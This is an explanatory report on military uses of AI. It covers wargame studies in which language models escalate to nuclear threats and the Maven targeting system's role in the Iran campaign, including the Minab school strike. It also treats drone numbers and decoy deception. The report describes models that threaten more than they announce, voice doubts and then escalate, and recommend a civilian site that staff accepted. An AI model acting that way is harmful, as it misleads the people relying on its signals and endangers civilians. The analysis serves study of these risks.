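Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. Writers on nuclear strategy have produced far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat or stop a war after the first nuclear strike. Governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires enemies to believe them, and officials voice their doubts only in private. A model that learns from the public record would therefore learn to act with too much resolve.

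The Japanese result fits this explanation, because a model may draw on different associations in each language. Claude's reasoning in Japanese included the moral consequences of a launch, although the instructions didn't mention them. But the training texts cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 had the same training texts in both studies, yet it launched in all 90 of Touchent's English runs and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

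Another possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Payne mostly argues that this training restrains models, suggesting that raters reward peaceful language and that this made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overcame that restraint. Panda and Reddie, however, describe Payne's hypothesis as one about how the training makes models escalate. An older result supports Payne's argument. As Elbaum and Panter point out, GPT-4-Base, the only model in the 2024 game without this training, escalated more than the others. But that is a single old model, and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training to check the hypothesis.

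The rules of the games matter as well. In Payne's tournament they favoured escalation and did not reward concessions, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. If the enemy launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a value of 80, a side that returns to its starting positions is 80 points below the enemy and loses territory. The smallest concession, at −5, widens the gap to 85. A tactical nuclear strike, at 450, puts the side 370 points above the enemy and wins territory. The enemy may strike back and both armies suffer losses, but the score does not count dead civilians, and no compromise lets both sides win.

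The rules even encouraged the first nuclear strike. A threat of strategic attack was worth only 350 points until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and its full 850 or 950 afterwards. The models were not shown these numbers, but they were shown who gained territory after each turn. Some scenarios also encouraged nuclear use openly. The first-strike scenario stated that success required "decisive nuclear action".

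League and Dawson got very different behaviour by changing the goal. In their game, models led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and could make any move they could describe. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its lack of a menu of moves, so they cannot tell which difference mattered more.

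*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) provides another counterexample, though it is weaker than it looks. In its model-driven version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation, but models are trained on accounts of how that crisis ended, and each path allowed at most four moves.

The umpire can also cause escalation, which Matlin calls escalation through adjudication. In the 2024 game, a language model updated the state of the world after every simulated day, so a dramatic summary could have provoked the players. Payne's tournament avoided this problem by calculating results with a fixed formula.

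Rules and goals do not fully explain the models' behaviour, because models behaved differently under the same ones. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. The most plausible explanation is that the goal and the rules determine whether escalation is advantageous, and training affects how readily a model escalates when it is. Researchers could test this by running many games with the same models and scenario, changing only the goal, then only the list of options.

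### Taking a model's advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A model is therefore more likely to influence a nuclear crisis as an adviser than as the decision-maker. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation.

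The experiments suggest how a model could reinforce a leader's blind spot. A president who believes that the war must be won by Friday might ask a model how to win it by Friday. The model would accept the goal and the deadline, and might recommend a nuclear threat that it would not have suggested otherwise. The president could then mistake this answer for independent support, although it was based largely on the assumptions in the question.

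Asking only once is also risky. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of independent runs on some question. If five officials each ask it once, the chance that at least one of them gets that advice is about 67%, and an official who already favours a threat can bring that answer to the meeting. Staffs could reduce this danger by reporting the full spread of answers, including how often they contradicted each other.

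A model's stated doubts do little to prevent escalation. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened strategic nuclear attack in the same turn. Its public signals were also unreliable, because once it reached the nuclear levels of escalation, it usually went further than it had announced. If leaders on both sides relied on such advisers, each side might misjudge how far the other was prepared to go.

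The list of options also affects what models recommend. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions and let models reject every listed answer, the models did so in 40 of 136 responses. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed included a nuclear element. Many combined existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A staff may therefore get more useful advice by letting a model propose its own course of action than by asking it to pick from five.

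A more cautious model is not always a better adviser, though. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model because its restraint taught opponents that they could pressure it. Payne's scoring exaggerates this disadvantage, but real governments also sometimes need to make credible threats. None of these experiments can show which advice would have protected a country best, because a nuclear crisis has no known correct answer to check the advice against.

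### Human leaders are different

These results are even less informative about wars that people lead, as Panda and Reddie's category-error objection implies. The models had no families or cities to lose, and no cabinet or general could argue with them or refuse an order. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack any equivalent.

Payne also notes that people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and suggests that the world may partly have been lucky. If human restraint is weaker than it seems, leaders and models differ less than the tournament implies.

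Too few studies directly compare models with people to settle this. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts. Lamparth and colleagues studied people, but in a game without nuclear options. None of the nuclear experiments included a human leader who received a model's advice and could reject it.

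## Planning strikes with AI

Officers who plan air strikes already receive AI recommendations in real wars and decide whether to follow them. In the American armed forces, their main tool is the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of a project that began in 2017 to search drone video for possible targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is one of the fullest public descriptions of the system and draws partly on Palantir documents.

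### Following one strike

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a truck that carries a radar. Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect far more data about the area than people can examine. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Computer-vision software therefore searches the images first and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts then confirm or correct the label.

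Maven maps the detection alongside the positions of friendly units and other intelligence, such as intercepted signals. The version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said that analysts without such tools had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask the system for lists of radars, missile batteries or communications sites, ranked by importance.

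The software next proposes a course of action, a detailed option for carrying out the strike. It ranks the available aircraft and missile units by distance, fuel and time to strike. According to press reports summarised by The Decoder, it also recommends a weapon, taking account of stocks and past results, and assesses the legal grounds for the attack. An officer reviews the proposal and can order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, drones and satellites record the damage, and the system can use the damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

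With a language model, an analyst can ask in ordinary words which radars have moved since yesterday, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. An unnamed official at the US agency for satellite intelligence said computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster.

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000.

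### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force compared AI with human planners in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The team that develops the Air Force's future command network led the experiments.

In DASH-2, held that summer, crews had to choose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. Within two weeks, six companies and one Air Force team watched the crews work and then built tools to help them. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The software was about 400 times faster per course of action, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

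Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Such errors are harder to notice than absurd ones. The general who described the results did not say how common they were.

Checking the options would shrink the software team's advantage. If an officer needed two minutes to check each option, whoever wrote it, the human team would need 22 minutes to write and check three options, and the software team would need just over 20 minutes for ten. The software team would be less than four times as fast per checked option.

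The problems in DASH-3, held in September 2025, were harder, such as redirecting aircraft after an attack on their base or protecting a disabled ship. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

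The Air Force both ran the test and scored it, and the 97% is the score of only one of the seven tools. Henley gives no scores for the other six. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores exaggerates its quality. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best would score about 93% on average through luck alone. That effect is too small to explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the comparison is still between the best tool and typical people.

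The winning company had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The human planners received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One planner had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The simulation could not fully include the weather, so organisers added it by hand. This made DASH-3 a limited test of the kind of error the earlier tools had made.

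DASH-3 is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat people at an unfamiliar planning problem, but weak evidence that it would beat an experienced staff at familiar work. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

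### When faster planning matters

The value of saving 18 minutes of planning depends on how long the rest of the strike takes. Suppose a strike on a bridge takes 180 minutes from the first image to the damage report: 60 minutes to collect and check images, 19 to plan, 20 for approval, 60 for the flight and 21 to assess the damage. If software cuts planning to one minute, the whole process still takes 162 minutes, or 10% less.

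Suppose a mobile missile launcher drives away 20 minutes after it appears. Finding it takes 2 minutes, planning the strike 19, approval 1 and the attacking missile's flight 3, so the missile lands 5 minutes too late. If planning takes 1 minute instead, the missile lands after 7 minutes, while the launcher is still there.

Planning is also the bottleneck when a staff has many targets and few planners. Ten planning teams would need almost 32 hours to plan strikes on 1,000 targets at 19 minutes each, but only an hour and 40 minutes at one minute each. The same software that shortens one bridge strike by 10% could let a staff plan 19 times as many strikes in a day, though the force would still need aircraft and missiles to carry them out.

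AI can shorten other steps too. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them in minutes with possible targets already marked. In the bridge example, cutting the image step from 60 minutes to 5 would save three times as much time as faster planning.

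AI saves the most time where almost all the delay comes from handling information. The head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). A pilot warned of a missile battery ahead can act on the warning immediately.

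### Maven and Claude in Operation Epic Fury

In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. In April, the White House counted more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among them. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, Stanley said that the military had used Maven for strike missions throughout the campaign.

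It is less clear how much of the tempo came from AI. Craig Jones, a scholar of war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of such speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without it. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, give a smaller figure, more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After the first day, the average fell to about 320 targets a day. Planners can prepare an opening list before a war begins, so rapid planning may have mattered least on the first day, on which CSIS bases its tenfold figure.

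Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven when the war began. The combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to Washington Post reporting based on unnamed sources. The Pentagon had just banned Claude because Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reports that the military kept using Claude while waiting for a replacement.

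In June, however, the government submitted a sworn statement in which Stanley said a version of xAI's Grok had played a part in 2,000 strikes, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The government was trying to protect an xAI data centre's power supply from a lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The published accounts do not show which model contributed to which strikes, or how often officers rejected a recommendation.

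The usage figures are better established. Classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next, and daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. These figures show how much the military relied on the system but don't measure the quality of its recommendations.

AI also helped with supply. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data scientists beside its operators for the first time, and they built about 33 applications in two weeks. One searched diplomatic cables for news that could affect the command, such as restrictions on bases and flight routes. Another summarized the previous day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, work that had occupied four or five people for hours, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). These tools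 have received much less attention than the target lists, although late cargo can delay a strike just as slow planning can.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. By July, however, he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. The campaign is strong evidence that AI helps a staff produce and process targets, but much weaker evidence that AI changed the outcome, which also depended on strategic judgement about what the strikes could achieve.

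### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed it to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the total at 168. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and by mid-September the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November.

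Most of what is known about the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in that investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Satellite images showed that walls now separated it from the military area and it had its own entrances and a playground. At least some American analysts had noticed the change, but nobody had entered it in the main targeting database (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*).

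Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources. They said some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence partly to staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

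In March, officials had told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Both accounts can be true, because people failed to correct the record, the software passed the mistake on, and other people accepted it. It is not known whether a slower staff without Maven would have caught the error or struck the school anyway.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, find inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It still cannot correct the main database, so an analyst has to act on any inconsistency it flags.

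### Can people check targets at this pace?

American commanders argue that speed saves lives on their own side because it lets them destroy missile launchers before they can fire. Cooper said that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and Klare reports that officers valued being able to keep striking before Iran could rebuild. The rapid warnings to pilots support this argument and carry little risk of hitting the wrong target.

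Critics answer that people cannot properly review targets at such a rate. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to make this bias worse, because the models present recommendations fluently and with precise coordinates. The Pentagon also requires its staff to adopt new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out where the models fail.

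The staffing figures from the exercises suggest how little time a small staff would have to review each target. If 1,000 targets need review in 24 hours and half the staff is on duty at any time, a staff of 2,000 would have 24 hours of staff time per target, and a staff of 20 would have about 14 minutes. The larger staff would spend much of that time gathering data, which Maven now does. But even if it spent only 3% on analysis, as Cukor's estimate implies, that would be about 43 minutes per target, three times what the small staff has. The military has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the actual time per target could be much longer or shorter.

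Stanley replies that people and machines both make mistakes and that each can catch the other's. People working fast on their own have killed civilians. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. A military could also spend the hours that AI saves on more careful review, although it would obviously be tempted to strike more targets instead.

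Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. There is little sign so far that AI reduces civilian harm without such requests. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, though it is hard to separate the software's effect from other changes in the campaign.

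Judging by Minab, extra minutes would help only if the reviewer used them to consult a second source. An officer who spent an hour rereading the database entry would still have seen the site listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility, while a few minutes with recent satellite images could have revealed the playground. A useful check therefore has to use evidence that the recommendation was not based on. AI could help by comparing every database entry with recent images, which is close to what the changes to Maven are meant to do.

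Images can't settle every case, though, because software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it. Shabibi describes an American raid in Syria in 2019, during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed and the commander ordered an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. A survivor said that the three were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected this claim.

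### When the enemy attacks the planners

Iran could do little to disrupt this system, although it struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer write that China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyber attacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. They argue that large traditional staffs are too slow and vulnerable. They recommend smaller staffs that use AI, with officers who can verify its recommendations and take over if the network fails. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

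A cell of 20 people is easier to hide, move and duplicate than a staff of 2,000, but it depends more on its data links and on distant computers. Stanley named computing capacity as a greater worry than the enemy, even during a war in which the enemy could barely threaten that capacity.

Jamming and attacks on satellites would also lengthen the steps that faster planning does not shorten. If the image step in the bridge example grew from 60 minutes to 240, the whole cycle would take 360 minutes with human planning and 342 with AI, a saving of only 5%. The images that did arrive would be older, and organised deception could fill them with false targets. Damage assessment would suffer too. A staff that could not see whether a radar had survived would have to fire another missile at it or risk leaving it in action. If local units lost contact with headquarters, they would have to approve strikes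 themselves, as mission command allows, with whatever data they had.

The same attacks would make rapid planning more valuable in other ways. If missiles closed an airfield and a staff had to replan 200 flights, ten teams would need more than six hours at 19 minutes per flight, but 20 minutes at one minute per flight. Redirecting aircraft from a damaged base was one of the problems in DASH-3. The software would still need data on which other runways were usable, and an enemy that had just hit one airfield would probably be trying to hit those too.

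Ammunition would be another limit, because a war with China could use up the best missiles long before the targets ran out. Stanley said the Iran war had shown the need to plan operations around a 90-day forecast of munitions stocks. Software that includes such a forecast could recommend holding missiles back for later weeks. In a long war, that might be more useful than producing another thousand targets in a day.

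## Numbers, concealment and command on the battlefield

A target list is useful only to a force that can reach the targets, tell them from decoys and get orders to the units that will attack. Burdette and colleagues at RAND treat these battlefield problems as three of four competitions between sides that both have AI: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, and central against local command. The fourth is between cyber attackers and defenders. They recommend that American forces use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". That would be a large change for armed forces that have long relied on small numbers of expensive weapons.

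### Three hundred good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

RAND's argument for quantity uses equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised during the First World War. Lanchester assumed that everyone on one side can shoot at anyone on the other. Suppose one side has A aircraft and the other has B, and that a single aircraft destroys enemies at the rate a or b. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

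dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. This is Lanchester's square law. A side's fighting strength equals the quality of its aircraft times the square of their number, and the stronger side still has aircraft when the other has none. The number is squared because each extra aircraft adds fire and also gives the enemy another target. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that doubling a force used to double its power, but after machine guns and better artillery arrived, it made the force four times as deadly.

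Suppose 300 advanced fighters face 950 cheap drones, and each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win, with about 304 left.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a summary of the RAND study, says these fighters kill nine enemies for every fighter lost. Under the square law, that ratio would hold only if the two sides had equal numbers. Here the 300 fighters shoot down about 646 drones, or roughly two each, because more than three drones attack each fighter from the start.

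The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs as Me 262s would have offset that advantage, since 3² is 9. RAND's analysts suggest that no side is likely to gain a much larger advantage over a sophisticated enemy, but one pair of aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit.

AI matters here mainly because it makes large forces cheaper. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or trained pilot, and a military could store it for years, as it does missiles. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost as much as 202 J-20s, so a drone force could be larger than a crewed one and still cost less.

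However, the two ratios come from different pairs of aircraft, and a J-20 may be much more than nine times as effective as a Valkyrie. Under the square law, a fighter that costs 4.7 times as much is worth the money if it is more than 22 times as effective, because 4.7² is about 22. Drones could also become more expensive, and if their price rose by about half, 950 would cost as much as the 300 fighters. The drones might cost less to maintain, because stored aircraft need less upkeep. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* notes that American government auditors put the lifetime upkeep of the F-35 fighter programme at $1.58 trillion.

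### When the square law fails

With 950 drones, the result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table below shows the result when one assumption is changed at a time, first for 950 drones and then for the 1,410 that the same money would buy.

| Assumption | 300 fighters against 950 drones | 300 fighters against 1,410 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can fire at everyone from the start | Drones win, 304 left | Drones win, 1,085 left |
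| Long-range missiles destroy 51 drones before the drones can fire | Fighters win, 14 left | Drones win, 1,018 left |
| Jamming keeps 20% of the drones out of the fight | Fighters win, 161 left | Drones win, 680 left |
| The drones arrive in two equal waves | Fighters win, 200 left | Drones win, 429 left |
| Aircraft fight only one-on-one duels | Fighters win, 194 left | Fighters win, 143 left |

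In the duels, neither side can concentrate fire, so a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than their square. The fighters kill nine drones for every fighter lost, however many drones are waiting.

Missile range could be a serious problem for the United States near Taiwan. According to an article in the online military magazine War on the Rocks, China can field more combat aircraft than the US Air Force, and its aircraft carry missiles with a significantly longer range. Cheap American drones could help with the numbers but would still have to survive until they were close enough to fire. The article recommends buying a version of LongShot, an experimental vehicle that aircraft release in flight to carry air-to-air missiles closer to the enemy.

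The equations also describe a single battle without reinforcements. The 304 drones that survive the first battle would lose to 102 fresh fighters. In a long war, the side that replaces its losses faster may win even if it loses the first battle.

### Drones in Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukraine shows how fast drones can be replaced. It makes four million a year, or about 11,000 a day, according to Scharre (2026). The US Army is acquiring 50,000. Scharre also reports that drones have overtaken artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties. A separate RAND study found that artillery had delivered most of the mass in Ukraine. Both findings can be true if artillery fires more but drones hit more often, or if the balance shifted between the periods they cover.

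The war in Ukraine is a poor test of the square law. Persistent drone surveillance makes it hard for either side to gather a large force, so the fighting rarely resembles a single clash in which everyone can shoot at everyone. Both armies also use drones in great numbers, which partly cancels the advantage either gains from them. Four million drones a year have helped Ukraine hold off a larger enemy but have not ended the war.

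AI explains only part of the drones' success, because most still need a human pilot or follow simple instructions, such as a list of points on a route. Autonomy has helped mainly against jamming. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last several hundred metres to a target by themselves after losing contact with the pilot. Some long-range models travel up to 600 miles without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. These drones give us less reason to expect jamming to decide the fight. Scharre predicts swarms of thousands of drones that coordinate their own attacks, which would remove the need for one pilot per drone.

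At sea, cheap weapons have destroyed expensive ones. In two years, Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with antiship missiles and with drone boats that cost about $300,000 each. In the Gulf, American forces have fired $4 million Patriot missiles at Iranian Shahed drones that cost about $35,000, a ratio of 114 to 1. Some estimates put the cost of a Shahed at only $7,000.

Price ratios of this kind can mislead because they leave out the value of what the Patriot was protecting. Iranian missiles destroyed an American E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million, and the few Patriots needed to save it would have cost far less than the plane. The ratio can also change quickly. The Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, less than half the usual estimate of a Shahed's cost. The shortage of missiles is a more serious problem than their price. By June, the United States had used roughly half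 of its Patriots, and Scharre expects it to take years to replace the interceptors it has used.

Ukraine's methods would not transfer easily to the Pacific. Guam, the site of major American air and naval bases, is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan, almost three times the range of the Ukrainian long-range drones. Ships or aircraft would have to carry smaller drones most of the way, and China would try to destroy those ships and aircraft before they could launch the drones. American drones also often contain Chinese components. The Pentagon has committed more than $1 billion to producing 340,000 cheap drones by 2027, but a large order would not by itself solve the problems of distance and Chinese components.

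### Decoys against sensor fusion

A large drone force is of little use if it cannot find the enemy. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) cites an argument by Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril, that sensors will make hiding "far more difficult, if not impossible". His argument depends on sensor fusion, which combines data from different instruments into one picture. A satellite might photograph a truck under a net, while a radar detects metal and a receiver picks up a military radio. Each clue is weak on its own, but fusion software can identify all three as probably coming from the same missile launcher.

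Armies use decoys to give the enemy a false picture of the battlefield. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* distinguishes physical deception, such as dummy vehicles and false positions, from technical deception, in which transmitters imitate the signals of real equipment. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera but not a radio receiver, so a good decoy has to fool both.

A second sensor helps an army screen out decoys only if it isn't fooled by all the same ones as the first. As an invented example, suppose an army hides 20 real launchers among 380 decoys, and an enemy sensor recognises 90% of the launchers but also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. The sensor flags 18 launchers and 38 decoys, so about two thirds of the missiles fired at flagged targets would be wasted. If the enemy adds a second sensor that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, and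 attacks only what both sensors flag, it will attack about 16 launchers and 4 decoys. But if the decoys that fool the first sensor also fool the second, it will still attack all 38.

Fusion therefore gives the finder a large advantage against crude decoys but almost none against decoys that fool every sensor at once. An earlier RAND report supports the first half of that conclusion, finding that combining different kinds of sensor reduces the threat from patterns designed to make an AI system overlook an object. It also found that such patterns are difficult to use outside the laboratory, and that simpler ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective.

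RAND's 2026 study predicts that AI will help the hiding side coordinate all this. A "fog of war machine", software for planning deception, could move decoys, generate false radio traffic, time real movements for gaps in satellite coverage and deliberately expose a few real units to confuse the enemy further. Military deception used to be haphazard and often depended on talented amateurs, but software could run it continuously throughout a campaign.

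Geist and Blumenthal described such machines in War on the Rocks in 2019, before today's language models. Their version included a way to mislead the enemy's software for detecting fakes. That software has to learn what genuine signals look like, so an army could add signs of forgery to its own genuine radio traffic. Generative AI makes the necessary fakes much easier to produce because it can imitate written messages and voices.

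Evidence so far covers only the simpler parts of this system. Ukraine fooled Russian forces with rudimentary decoys in 2022, as another article in War on the Rocks notes, and even a crude decoy succeeds if it draws an expensive missile. Yet the difficulty of massing troops in Ukraine suggests that, near the front, the side trying to find forces has the advantage over the side trying to hide them. China is preparing to do both. Defense One (2025) reports that a Chinese drone regiment trained in 2023 to tell real targets from fakes, and that Chinese researchers worked in a 2024 study on underwater drones that could ignore acoustic decoys.

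The advantage also depends on what a force has to do. A missile launcher can stay in a tunnel for a week, but a radar has to transmit to be useful, and an invasion fleet has to cross the water. Deception might hide which ships carry troops or where they will land, but it could not hide hundreds of ships in the Taiwan Strait.

### Is finding too hard for computers?

According to ScienceBlog's summary, RAND supports its case that the hider has the advantage with a computer science result that information fusion is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and one that did would also quickly solve a huge family of other difficult problems. RAND concludes that even a superintelligent AI might fail to make sense of the battlefield in time.

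Part of the problem is working out which detections from different sensors belong to the same vehicle. If two sensors each detect 20 vehicles, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the detections, but a standard algorithm finds the best pairing almost instantly. With three or more sensors, finding the best match becomes NP-hard.

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, however, and a commander may never meet one. Planning the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies find good routes every day. Fusion software can reject most matches immediately, because a truck cannot be in two places 50 kilometres apart at the same time. It also doesn't need the best possible answer, because matching 18 of 20 launchers correctly could be enough for a devastating strike.

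An enemy can try to create hard cases on purpose, for example by placing decoys where several explanations fit the data equally well. This makes RAND's argument stronger for war than for delivery routes. But the enemy would need many convincing decoys and some knowledge of its opponent's software, and it could not easily tell whether the decoys had worked.

The argument weakened further in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes the refutation and its computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Many results showing that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis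 and have lost that support. The refutation did not make NP-hard problems easy. Their solution times may still grow too fast for any real computer, and nobody has proved whether a quick method for all of them exists.

RAND's better argument, which does not depend on computing, is that an AI system cannot analyse information it does not have. If a decoy and a real launcher look the same to every sensor, no algorithm can tell them apart, however fast it runs. The finder must then get new information, perhaps by sending a drone closer, or attack both. Hiders can therefore still win against a superintelligent enemy, but only while they can stop it from getting a better look.

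### Headquarters or the unit at the front

RAND predicts that mission command will survive the adoption of AI, meaning that senior leaders will set the aim and local units will decide how to reach it. It does not expect a single brilliant system at headquarters to direct every unit, or swarms to fight with almost no direction.

Units and headquarters know different things. A company commander can see that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that an enemy brigade is moving towards the next one. AI can help both think faster, but it does not automatically give either one the other's information. If a headquarters relies on reports that are 30 minutes old, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres from its last known position.

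RAND's argument is strongest when communications are poor. With good links, cameras on every drone and vehicle could send headquarters much of what local commanders see. Decisions have stayed local partly because people cannot watch so many video feeds at once, but AI could. Central direction can go far against a weak opponent. In the war against Iran, American headquarters often redirected aircraft to new targets in mid-flight. If China cut the links that make this possible, units that had never practised deciding for themselves would be in serious trouble.

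When weapons are scarce, central control can help avoid wasting them. If five ships detect the same enemy frigate and each fires four missiles at it, when four in total would have sunk it, the fleet wastes 16 missiles. A central system that assigned the frigate to one ship would save them, and over a long war such savings could matter more than faster local decisions. But the ships could also prevent the waste by exchanging a short message, so headquarters would not have to control every detail.

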